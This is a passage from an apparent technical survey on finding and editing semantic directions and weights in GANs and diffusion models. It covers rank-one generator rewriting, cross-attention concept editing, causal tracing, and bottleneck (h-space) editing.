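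−log [ Σ over j ≠ i of exp(sim(f_i^k, f_j^k)/τ) / Σ over j and l ≠ k of exp(sim(f_i^k, f_j^l)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two changes, and the constant τ sets how strongly the loss favours close matches. The numerator compares the effects of the same direction on different images, and the denominator compares the effects of different directions. This contrastive learning loss is therefore low when a direction has the same effect on every image and a different effect from the other directions. The direction can also depend on the starting code, through a matrix or a small network, so the same edit can move different codes in different directions.

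Yüksel and colleagues learned 32 directions from BigGAN's images of one bird, the bulbul, and many of them also worked on other classes. A direction that made the bird sit on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up. They report that people found 82% of the directions meaningful, but their listed answers support this only if "maybe" counts as yes. On average, people answered "yes" for 14.4 of the 32 directions, "maybe" for 10.0 and "no" for 6.2. The study did not include ratings of random directions, so it is hard to judge how good these results are.

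On StyleGAN2 faces, LatentCLR was about as effective as the older methods, GANSpace and SeFa. An attribute predictor gave the unedited faces an average smile score of 0.74. Moving backwards along each method's smile direction lowered the score to 0.05 with GANSpace, 0.11 with LatentCLR and 0.50 with SeFa. The three methods gave similar results for age and lipstick.

Since then, the search has mostly moved to diffusion models, including the bottleneck of their U-Nets. *ELROND* (2026) starts with several images that a text-to-image model generated from the same prompt. It computes gradients that indicate how the vector for one word of the prompt would have to change to turn one image into another. It then applies PCA to these gradients or trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each gradient as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Both approaches find directions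 along which a single concept varies, without needing pairs of contrasting prompts. The method therefore uses variance as a criterion again, but only within one concept that the user has already named.

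## Rewriting a generator's weights

Moving a latent code or switching off a unit alters one image at a time and leaves the generator unchanged. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights instead, which affects every image the generator makes afterwards. For example, they pasted a hat onto one generated horse, and the edited generator then produced hats on horses of many sizes and poses, although its training photographs contain no horses wearing hats.

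It is hard to change one of a generator's behaviours without disturbing the others. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights until the generator reproduces a few edited examples, but a StyleGAN2 generator has about 30 million weights, so it can match the examples closely without carrying the change over to other images. Bau and colleagues therefore edited a single layer and let its weights change only along a direction they calculated by treating the layer as a memory.

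### A convolutional layer as a memory

Take a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters. At each image position, the 512 input activations form a vector k, the key. The layer multiplies k by a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns:

v = Wk

The result, called the value v, is a 3 × 3 patch of 256-channel features around that position. The layer adds up the overlapping patches from all positions to get its output. This is ordinary convolution with the weights arranged as one large matrix.

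In the generators Bau and colleagues studied, similar keys tend to occur at the same kind of place in different images, and a value drawn by itself, with all other positions set to zero, produces a recognisable piece of the picture. They compared these isolated pieces with patches cut from complete images and found the match good enough for editing in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and from layer 4 on in a Progressive GAN. This check matters more than the analogy with memory, because one can read any weight matrix as a memory.

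If all the keys had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, the matrix

W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

would store them perfectly. Multiplying it by k_j gives v_j, because k_iᵀk_j is zero for every other key. One could add a new pair without affecting the old ones, as long as its key was perpendicular to theirs. A real layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so the keys overlap and any new entry disturbs some of the others.

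### The update that disturbs other keys least

Let the columns of K be keys collected from many images, and the columns of V the values that the original weights W0 return for them. Bau and colleagues want new weights that return a chosen value v* for the key k* and change the other values as little as possible:

minimise ‖V − WK‖², subject to Wk* = v*

Without the constraint, W0 is already a solution, and it satisfies W0KKᵀ = VKᵀ. With the constraint, setting the derivative to zero adds one term:

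W1KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Here Λ is a column vector with one Lagrange multiplier for each row of W. Writing C for KKᵀ and subtracting the equation for W0 gives (W1 − W0)C = Λk*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric,

W1 = W0 + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The edit adds a rank-one matrix Λdᵀ, the product of a column vector and a row vector, to the original weights W0. The direction d = C⁻¹k* depends on the key k* and on how keys are distributed, but not on the new value v*. For any key k, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ(d·k), so d determines where the change applies and how strongly, and Λ determines what changes there. The constraint W1k* = v* gives Λ = (v* − W0k*)/(d·k*).

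A two-dimensional example shows why C matters. Let W0 be the identity matrix and C = diag(4, 1), so keys vary more along the first coordinate. The new pair is k* = (1, 1) and v* = (1, 3), but the original weights return (1, 1) for k*. Then d = (0.25, 1), d·k* = 1.25 and Λ = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6). The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6), and it maps k* to v*.

The update shifts the output by 0.4 for the common key (1, 0) and by 1.6 for the rare key (0, 1). If the update ran along k* itself, Λ would be (0, 1) and the output would shift by 1.0 for either key. Summed over all the keys that C summarises, the squared shift is 3.2, against 5 for the update along k*.

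A real layer also applies offsets, normalisation and other nonlinear steps after the multiplication, so no formula gives Λ exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d and search for Λ by gradient descent:

Λ1 = the Λ that minimises ‖v* − f(k*; W0 + Λdᵀ)‖

where f is the whole layer. A pasted object usually covers several positions, each with its own key, so they also allow updates with several directions at once. To show how widely the edit should apply, the user marks similar places in a few more images, such as the heads of four other horses. The program condenses the keys at those places into one or a few directions that stand out most from ordinary keys. In most of their experiments, Bau and colleagues let gradient descent change the layer's weights freely and project the change back onto the allowed directions every ten steps. An edit takes about eight seconds.

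### Spires, trees and watermarks

In a StyleGAN2 church generator, Bau and colleagues replaced domes with spires in one edit and with trees in another. For each edit, they used a segmenter on 10,000 images to count how many dome pixels had changed to the target class, and masked LPIPS to measure how much the rest of the image had changed.

| Method | Domes to spires: pixels changed | Masked LPIPS | Domes to trees: pixels changed | Masked LPIPS |
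| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted directions, several context images | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Restricted directions, one image | 90.14% | 0.04 | 39.72% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |

Restricting the directions of the edit protected the rest of the image. Editing one layer without that restriction changed the surroundings about as much as fine-tuning everything did. The edit to trees had rank one, but the edit to spires used ten directions, so the 92.03% for spires is not a rank-one result.

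That figure is also less specific than it seems, because the segmenter counted any dome pixel that became a building pixel, so replacing the dome with a plain wall would have counted too. People judged the original churches more realistic than the edited ones in 63.8% of pairwise comparisons. A similar edit to a face generator raised the share of smiling faces only from 78.37% to 84.37%. Fine-tuning raised it to 85.78%, but with a masked LPIPS of 0.40, compared with 0.04 for the edit.

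The trees growing out of towers are still informative because the original generator doesn't draw them. Moving a latent code often failed to produce unusual combinations, such as a child with wrinkles. Here, the layers after the edit could render a combination that the earlier layers had never caused them to render, so at least for images like these, the final layers' rendering ability was not the obstacle.

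The church generator also reproduces watermark text from its training photographs, across the middle or bottom of the picture. Bau and colleagues used these watermarks to compare weight editing with the unit ablation of *GAN Dissection*. They marked the text in ten generated images and found the 60 units most strongly associated with it. In 1,000 images, the unmodified generator produced 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the top 30 units removed all those in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing all 60 still left 4 and began to distort the churches. A rank-one weight edit removed all the visible watermarks and changed little else in the pictures.

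The rank-one edit relied on ablation for its target, an image that zeroing the 30 units had successfully cleaned, but it still did better than ablation. A likely reason is that ablation removes everything the 30 units contribute at every position, whereas the term Λ(d·k) is large only where the local features resemble watermark text. This suggests that the text corresponds more closely to a direction across many units than to a set of individual units.

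### Windows and reflections

In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, Bau and colleagues also edited a relation between two distant parts of a scene. When they added windows to a wall by activating the units that match windows, bright reflections appeared on shiny tabletops. Removing the windows removed the reflections.

To reverse the relation between windows and reflections, Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens, each with the window units on and again with them off. A person masked the areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed between the two versions. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights of one layer so that, inside the masks, a kitchen with windows would give the dark output and a kitchen without windows the bright one. Because there was no single key to overwrite, the search also had to find the direction of the weight change. Every ten steps, a singular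 value decomposition reduced the accumulated change to its closest rank-one approximation. They ran the search on each layer separately and kept layer 6, which had the smallest remaining error. In the edited generator, adding windows weakens the reflections and removing them strengthens the reflections.

The best evidence for a learned relation comes from the unedited generator, where switching on the window units by hand changed the tabletop. The generator therefore computes the tabletop partly from those units, but they could represent something broader than windows, such as daylight in the room.

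The inversion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search was designed to produce it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that optimised edits at several randomly chosen places in language models worked equally well. An edit to layer 6 that reverses the reflections therefore doesn't show that layer 6 stores a rule about light.

The restriction to rank one matters because such an edit can work only if the features at or near the tabletop already differ according to whether there is a window elsewhere in the room, and one direction is enough to read off the difference. Suppose that d·k at the tabletop is +1 when the room has a window and −1 when it doesn't, and that the brightness of the reflection equals d·k. An edit that adds −2 times d·k to the brightness turns +1 into −1 and −1 into +1, which inverts the relation. If d·k were the same with and without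 a window, the edit would add the same amount in both cases and could not swap them.

In the terms used earlier, the window is readable at the tabletop and the reflection is controllable from there. Switching the window units shows that the generator uses the connection. The generator could do all of this without a model of how light travels. Bau and colleagues illustrate the inversion with example images and don't report how often it works on new kitchens. A useful control would be to train the same kind of edit to make windows affect something they normally leave alone, such as the colour of the floor. If that worked equally well, the inversion would be stronger evidence of the search's flexibility than of the original relation.

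### Changing what a word leads to

Weight edits to a text-to-image diffusion model with cross-attention can conveniently target the words of the prompt. Each cross-attention layer has a matrix W_K that turns a word's vector c into an attention key and a matrix W_V that turns it into an attention value. In the memory analogy, c corresponds to k, and each matrix stores its own associations. Both matrices receive only text, so their outputs for a given prompt are the same at every denoising step and for every starting noise.

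Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used these matrices to change what the model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. Their method, TIME, takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses". The vector for "roses" differs between the two, because the text encoder has already mixed some information about "blue" into it. For each matrix W, TIME finds a new matrix W′ that minimises

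Σ ‖W′c_i − Wc_i*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where c_i is a word's vector in the source prompt and c_i* is the same word's vector in the destination prompt. With v_i* = Wc_i*, the solution is

W′ = (λW + Σ v_i*c_iᵀ)(λI + Σ c_ic_iᵀ)⁻¹

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit affects 16 layers and 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights, and takes about 0.4 seconds. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits using CLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image matches a text. After editing, 88.10% of images generated from the source prompt showed the new attribute, up from 10.50% before. So did 69.04% of images generated from related prompts, such as "a puppy" after an edit that turned dogs green.

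The edits also affected prompts they were meant to leave alone, so a cat might turn green too. For these prompts, the share of images matching the original description fell from 90.13% to 68.34%. One possible cause is that the λ term in the formula penalises changes in all directions equally, so an edit to a single word runs along that word's own vector. In the two-dimensional example, this kind of update shifted the common key by 1.0 instead of 0.4.

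Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the general penalty with a list P of concepts to preserve. For a list E of concepts to edit, their method (UCE) minimises

Σ over E of ‖Wc_i − v_i*‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wc_j − W_old c_j‖²

and has the solution

W = (Σ_E v_i*c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_jc_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_ic_iᵀ + Σ_P c_jc_jᵀ)⁻¹

If there is only one concept c to edit, the edit is a rank-one update along C⁻¹c, where C is the sum of c_jc_jᵀ over the preserved concepts. Bau and colleagues derived the same direction for GANs, but UCE treats the new value as a goal to balance against preservation. In the two-dimensional example, UCE would raise the second coordinate of the output from 1 to 2.11 instead of 3. TIME is the special case in which the preserved vectors are the coordinate axes.

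Gandikota and colleagues erased artists' styles by editing the model so that each artist's name produced the same output as a general word such as "art". From a list of 1,000 artists, they erased some and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 artists raised the FID on ordinary prompts only from 14.49 to 15.09, but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40. The number of edits may not be the only cause of this increase, because erasing more artists also left fewer on the preserve list. Even with 100 artists erased, the LPIPS between images from the original and edited models was 0.30, so the same prompt and starting noise often gave a visibly different picture of similar quality.

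They used the same formula to balance gender and race in images of professions. The new value for "doctor" is the old one plus small amounts of the vectors for the chosen attributes. The program generates images, measures the proportions and adjusts those amounts until each proportion is within 5 percentage points of its target. It then moves the profession to the preserve list so edits to other professions don't undo the result.

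Later methods have mainly increased the number of edits or reduced the number of weights involved. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one method that removes up to 100 concepts and another that makes more than 1,000 changes at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeatedly applies a closed-form update to get a sparse cross-attention matrix, with many entries equal to zero.

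All these cross-attention edits change how words affect the image but leave the rest of the image network unchanged, so a model may still be able to generate a concept after an edit stops the usual words from producing it.

### Causal tracing

TIME and UCE edit every cross-attention layer because that is where text enters the image network. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, instead searched for the layers that matter for a given attribute. They adapted causal tracing, a method from research on language models, which compares three runs:

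- The clean run uses the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", so the image loses the style.
- The restored run repeats the corrupted run but copies one layer's activations from the clean run. If the layer is in the U-Net, it does this at every denoising step.

Basu and colleagues call the layer causal if the style returns. They judged whether it had returned by the CLIP score between the restored image and the original caption, with a threshold based on human ratings of a few prompts. They tested objects, styles, colours and actions in Stable Diffusion.

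They divided the U-Net into 70 layers and found that the causal layers were spread widely and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer at the bottleneck could restore only actions. They were surprised that most cross-attention layers were not causal, since the text enters the U-Net there.

Restoring a U-Net layer brings back more than the missing word, because the copied activations come from a run that was already generating the right image and contain much of that image. Basu and colleagues found that restoring certain layers brought the image close to the original even when they had corrupted the whole prompt. Such a layer carries enough information to produce the style, but the model may store its knowledge of Van Gogh elsewhere.

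The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only one layer was causal for all four attributes, the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject. This may be partly because it comes first, so every later layer recomputes its output from the repaired value. Basu and colleagues then edited this layer's output matrix with a least-squares formula much like TIME's. The edit took under a second and removed styles and objects about as well as fine-tuning methods that take roughly 1,000 times longer. The same edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers had little effect, so in this case tracing did identify the right layer to edit.

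A follow-up paper, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), found that this result did not carry over to newer models. Neither SD-XL nor DeepFloyd, which use different text encoders, had a single causal layer in the text encoder. In the U-Net, only about 5% of SD-XL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layers.

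LocoGen finds the cross-attention layers that control an attribute, such as style. Most layers receive the original prompt, while a few neighbouring ones receive a prompt without the attribute, such as "a house in the style of a painting", which names no artist. LocoGen tries every group of neighbouring layers and picks the one that removes the attribute most completely. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough for style. Five people compared images before and after the swap and confirmed the change in 92.58% of their judgements.

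For Stable Diffusion 1.5, tracing found that cross-attention mostly doesn't matter, while LocoGen found style in two cross-attention layers. These results are compatible because tracing tests whether one layer can bring back the style when the others have lost the word, whereas LocoGen tests whether the style disappears when a few layers lose the word and the others keep it. Tracing is similar to inserting units in a GAN, and LocoGen to ablating them. Like ablation, LocoGen is the better test of what the model uses.

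### Tracing and editing can favour different layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the choice of layer in the language model GPT-J explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The evidence from image models is mixed on whether tracing finds the layers where edits work. In Stable Diffusion, it found the right layer in the text encoder but mostly missed the U-Net's cross-attention layers, which TIME and UCE edit successfully. LocoGen is better at finding which of these layers to edit, perhaps because it changes the input to the matrices whose weights an editor would change. Basu and colleagues applied LocoEdit, a least-squares edit, to the layers LocoGen had found. This removed styles and objects and updated facts in SD-XL and several versions of Stable Diffusion, and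 worked better than editing all the layers.

Finding the layers that control an attribute may not be enough to edit it. LocoGen also found controlling layers in DeepFloyd, but they depended on the prompt. Layer 6 controlled the identity of the British monarch, and layer 12 controlled that of the US president. LocoEdit then failed at these layers. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's text encoder, which spreads information about the subject over later words, while LocoEdit changes only the output for the subject's last word. LocoGen may therefore have identified the right layers even though the edit failed.

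Redundancy is another, more general reason not to expect a single best layer to edit. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, transformers can hold the same information in many components at once. An edit to one component may therefore fail because others still supply the information, or it may succeed even though edits elsewhere could also have worked.

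### Localisation in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for such layers in three transformer-based generators, PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. For each block, they measured how much a word adds to the image tokens:

contribution = ‖Σ over heads h of a_h v_h W_h‖

An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a block. In head h, a_h is the weight that an image token gives to a word, v_h is the word's value vector, and W_h is the output matrix. Zarei and colleagues averaged a measure computed from these terms over image tokens, prompts and starting noises, then ranked the blocks by that average.

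A large contribution doesn't prove that a block matters, so they checked the ranking by giving the top blocks a neutral prompt, as in LocoGen. For FLUX, they ran the model once with each prompt and copied the chosen blocks' text activations from the neutral run into the other, because FLUX's text tokens change from block to block.

Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. Swapping the prompt in four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12. In FLUX, animals were harder to remove this way than copyrighted characters, celebrities or landmarks.

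In PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues also tried every set of six consecutive blocks. The best set lowered a measure of stylistic similarity by 0.0812, while the six blocks with the largest contributions lowered it by 0.0700. Ranking blocks by contribution is therefore a good approximation and about 28 times faster, but it doesn't find the most effective blocks.

They then fine-tuned only five blocks to remove a style from the model. This worked about as well as tuning the whole model, did less damage to other styles, was 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. Training fewer weights would probably limit the damage whichever blocks were chosen, so a comparison with full fine-tuning can't show that these five blocks are better than another five.

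Researchers still compare newer methods with closed-form edits. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE and LocoEdit among its baselines because they need no retraining and aren't tied to one architecture. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces individual learned features rather than whole layers in FLUX and reports that this gives more localised targets for steering.

All these searches start from something the prompt mentions. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the gender of "a person". They generated images from such prompts, labelled them with a classifier and trained a linear probe on every layer to predict the label. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. This makes sense because a prompt that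 doesn't mention gender gives cross-attention little information about it.

They tested the probes' ranking by shifting activations along the probe directions. Doing this after self-attention reduced the gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.085, where 0 means equal proportions. Doing it after cross-attention in the same blocks reduced the imbalance only to 0.365. So the layers where a choice is easiest to read were also better places to change it, although TIME can override some default choices through cross-attention by supplying the missing information as text.

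Zaleska and colleagues compared selected layers with random ones in SD-XL by steering 100 images of "the USA president" toward Barack Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the image much more. Some of the successes may have needed no steering, since the unedited model often draws Obama for this prompt. Because random layers worked about half the time, a successful edit at a chosen layer is weak evidence that the layer matters more than others, unless the edit has been tried at other layers too.

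## Editing the bottleneck of a diffusion model

StyleGAN computes a face from 512 numbers, and adding a vector to them changes the face. A diffusion model has no such short code. The nearest equivalent is the starting noise x_T, which has as many numbers as the picture itself (196,608 for a 256 × 256 colour picture), and the standard sampler draws that many new random numbers at every step. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) also contrasts the low-dimensional latent spaces of GANs with the noise space of diffusion models.

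The deterministic sampler DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) leaves out the added noise, so x_T alone determines the image. Running it backwards finds the starting noise for a real photograph, from which the sampler can reconstruct the photograph almost perfectly. *FLUID* (2025), a method for disguising people's identity in photographs, uses diffusion models instead of GANs for this reason, since recovering a photograph's latent code in a GAN is much less accurate.

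But x_T is hard to edit. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) point out in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* that adjusting it until the picture matches a description gives distorted images or the wrong change. Haas and colleagues looked for a smile direction by averaging the differences between smiling and non-smiling examples. They needed more than 200 labelled examples to get a usable direction in x_T, but only a few when they used the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck.

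Kwon and colleagues chose the bottleneck because no skip connection feeds into it, its grid is the smallest in the network, and it comes just before the layers that build the image back up. In their face model, the bottleneck has 8 × 8 positions and 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers. Over 1,000 steps, h-space has about 33 million numbers, many more than the image, so it is not a compact code.

To check the choice of the bottleneck, they trained the same kind of edit at every layer in turn. Edits at the first six layers hardly changed the image. Edits at the layers on either side of the bottleneck could produce the change but were hard to tune, and edits at later layers produced severe artifacts. *CASL* (2026), which trains a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck, cites this comparison as demonstrating that the layer has the richest and most disentangled semantic information. That overstates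 the result, because the comparison consists of example edits and shows only where one training recipe works best.

### The asymmetric step

One DDIM step can be written as a sum of two terms:

x_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · P_t + D_t

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

D_t = √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) · ε

Here ε is the network's noise prediction for x_t. P_t is the clean image left after removing all the predicted noise at once. D_t points back toward the noisy image and restores most of the noise, so the result is slightly cleaner than x_t.

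To edit the image, Kwon and colleagues run the U-Net twice at each step. The ordinary run gives ε. The second run replaces the bottleneck activations h_t with h_t + Δh_t and gives a different prediction ε̃. They use ε̃ only in the first term:

x_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · P_t(ε̃) + D_t(ε)

They call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. Its purpose is to stop the edit from cancelling itself. If ε̃ = ε + Δε went into both terms, the next image would change by

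Δx = [ √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √(1 − β_t) ] · Δε

where β_t = 1 − ᾱ_t/ᾱ_(t−1) is the small amount of noise associated with one step. With ᾱ_t = 0.5 and β_t = 0.01, for example, the shift contributes −0.711Δε through the first term and +0.704Δε through the second, which leaves −0.007Δε. Editing only the first term has an effect about 100 times as large. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a symmetric edit is negligible, and they show that adding random noise to both terms leaves the final picture almost unchanged.

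The calculation is correct for one step, but it doesn't show that the whole edit has a negligible effect. Collecting the terms in ε shows that the network's own prediction enters x_(t−1) with the same small coefficient. If that made a contribution negligible, the network itself would have a negligible effect on the picture. Small contributions add up over hundreds of steps when they all point in the same direction, as those from a semantic edit can, unlike those from random noise drawn afresh at each step.

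Haas and colleagues found that symmetric edits do work. When they put Δh into both terms and adjusted the strength of the edit, they got results very similar to those of the asymmetric process. The asymmetric step amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for it, and it requires a second run of the U-Net. It also combines two noise predictions that ordinary sampling would never combine, so the symmetric version is the cleaner experiment. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still uses the asymmetric version.

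### Finding the shift

Kwon and colleagues find Δh using CLIP, which converts images and texts to vectors. They take the difference ΔT between the vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and the difference ΔI between the vectors for the edited and unedited versions of P_t. The main loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between ΔI and ΔT, and a second term penalises changes to the pixels. They train a small network f_t to compute Δh_t from h_t and the step number, rather than optimising a separate shift for each step. Training takes 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, and the diffusion model's weights stay fixed.

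Editing the bottleneck produced smiling dogs and churches that look like department stores. Kwon and colleagues compared the method with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. Their 80 participants preferred the bottleneck edits overall in 94.9% of cases for ordinary facial expressions, 76.8% for churches, and 63.1% for changes that take a face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Neanderthal. The bottleneck edits also scored higher on a CLIP-based measure (0.921 against 0.813 for smiling), but this is weaker evidence than the human ratings because CLIP had guided the training of both methods.

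A simpler method uses labelled samples. Haas and colleagues generated faces, scored them with an attribute classifier, and subtracted the mean activations of the lowest-scoring faces from those of the highest-scoring ones. They did this for every denoising step, so each "direction" is a series of vectors. Many of the directions were entangled, which they corrected with the projection that Shen and colleagues had used in GANs. They measured the effect of each edit with CLIP, which they had not used to find the directions. The table shows the change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any of the other four.

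| Direction | Intended change | Largest side effect | Intended change after projection | Largest side effect after projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

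Three of the five original directions changed some other attribute more than their own. After projection, none did, though the glasses direction came close, with its effect on the hat score rising from 0.14 to 0.36. The age direction still added glasses almost as strongly as before (0.38, down from 0.40).

The unsupervised methods from GANs have counterparts here. Haas and colleagues applied principal component analysis to h_t at each step and joined components of the same rank across steps into one direction. In a face model, several of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes, and longer ones degraded the image. In models of churches and bedrooms, the components had effects that were harder to interpret than in the face model. Joining components by rank also assumes that, for example, the third component corresponds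 to the same factor at step 800 as at step 400, but the method does not ensure this.

Principal components mostly gave global changes. For local ones, Haas and colleagues looked at a single image and asked which small changes to h_t alter the network's output most. The Jacobian

J_t = ∂ε/∂h_t

records how every output value responds to every bottleneck value. For a small shift v, the output changes by J_t v, and the unit vectors that maximise its length are the leading right singular vectors of J_t. SeFa does the same with a GAN's weight matrix, but J_t depends on the image and the step. The same vectors also change the predicted clean image P_t most, because its derivative is a constant times J_t.

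J_t has about six billion entries, too many to store conveniently. Haas and colleagues therefore use power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by J_tᵀJ_t. Each multiplication stretches the part along the leading singular vector most, until the result points almost entirely in that direction. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without forming the matrix. The resulting directions open and close the eyes or mouth and raise the eyebrows. Haas and colleagues apply a direction found at one step to all the steps.

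The calculation covers one step because differentiating through the whole chain of steps could take too much computation for large models, as *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. A direction that changes one noise prediction a lot may not be the one that changes the finished picture most.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, use a different Jacobian, ∂h_t/∂x_t. Its leading right singular vectors are the changes to the noisy image that move the bottleneck activations most. Here h-space serves only as a measuring device, and the edit itself is to x_t, at a single step. Adding a singular vector v directly sometimes gives noisy results, so Park and colleagues use the difference it makes to the network's prediction, scaled by a strength γ:

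x̃_t = x_t + γ · [ ε_θ(x_t + v) − ε_θ(x_t) ]

The rest of the process then runs normally. Random vectors badly distorted the images, but random vectors projected onto the 50 leading singular vectors made meaningful changes, such as a different pose.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, adapted Voynov and Babenko's search for directions that a second network can tell apart. Fixing the length of the directions was not enough to keep the images realistic, because the distribution of h is unknown. In early attempts, every digit turned into the same meaningless pattern. Adding a discriminator solved this, and shifted faces had an FID of 16.70, compared with 15.79 for unshifted faces.

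| Images | Directions searched for | Accuracy of the second network | Share people found interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Dogs | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The two scores give opposite rankings, probably because Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched for more directions than there were factors, so many of the directions were mixtures of factors. They gave no figures for random directions, arguing that these would push the images outside the training distribution. However, Kwon and colleagues had found that faces stayed realistic after random shifts of the same length as their smile edit, so a random baseline at moderate strength seems feasible.

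*SCALEX* (2025) criticises the principal-component and Jacobian methods for relying on people to inspect the images and name each direction, which makes large-scale analysis difficult. The same problem occurs in GANs.

### Linearity, transfer and consistency

Kwon and colleagues report that in h-space, scaling Δh scales the change in the image, adding two shifts combines their effects, and a shift found on one image works on others and at other steps. Most of the evidence is example images.

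To test linearity, they trained a smile edit and multiplied it by different amounts. The smile grew and shrank gradually, and negative multiples removed it, although training had covered only the positive direction. The edits also transferred between samplers with different numbers of steps. A shift trained with 40 steps gave a similar change with 1,000 steps when they multiplied it by 40/1,000, which keeps the sum of all the shifts the same. This suggests that the effects of the shifts add up roughly linearly, at least for the attributes they tried.

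Averaging Δh_t over 20 images and applying the average to new faces gave almost the same results as computing a shift for each face. Averaging over the steps as well, to get one fixed vector for every face and step, still worked, with occasional slight differences, for example in the hair. The fixed vector worked less well for changes outside the training data, and its distance from Δh_t grew as denoising went on.

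Transfer also failed in a model trained on ImageNet, where the images are more varied. A single orange, a pile of oranges, a cut orange and a segment each needed a different shift, so Kwon and colleagues had to collect similar images before training an edit.

For each image, Park and colleagues took the 50 directions in h-space that respond most to changes in x_t, then calculated the angles between these sets of directions for different images. The sets were most similar at the start of denoising and became less similar later. Accordingly, directions taken from another image gave consistent edits at the first step, T, but unsatisfactory ones at 0.6T. Sets from different steps were similar in a model of aligned celebrity faces but differed much more in an ImageNet model. So the convenient geometry of h-space is partly due to the simplicity of face datasets, in which eyes and mouths are always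 in about the same place.

Two papers found some consistency across timesteps in other settings. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the bottleneck activations of a latent diffusion model formed separate clusters for different artists at all the noise levels tested. This shows that the artist can be identified from h, but not that moving h changes the style. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) computes steering directions from images with added noise and reports that the directions remain aligned over the middle and late parts of sampling. This alignment allows one direction to be used at many steps without computing gradients during generation.

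### When edits take hold

Diffusion models settle the overall layout early and fine detail late. Kwon and colleagues therefore apply Δh only from step 1,000 down to a step t_edit, then let the model run normally, and add some fresh noise near the end to improve quality. They choose t_edit with a rule based on LPIPS, a perceptual distance. The edit stops when the distance between the original image and the predicted clean image P_t falls to

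0.33 − 0.33 · d

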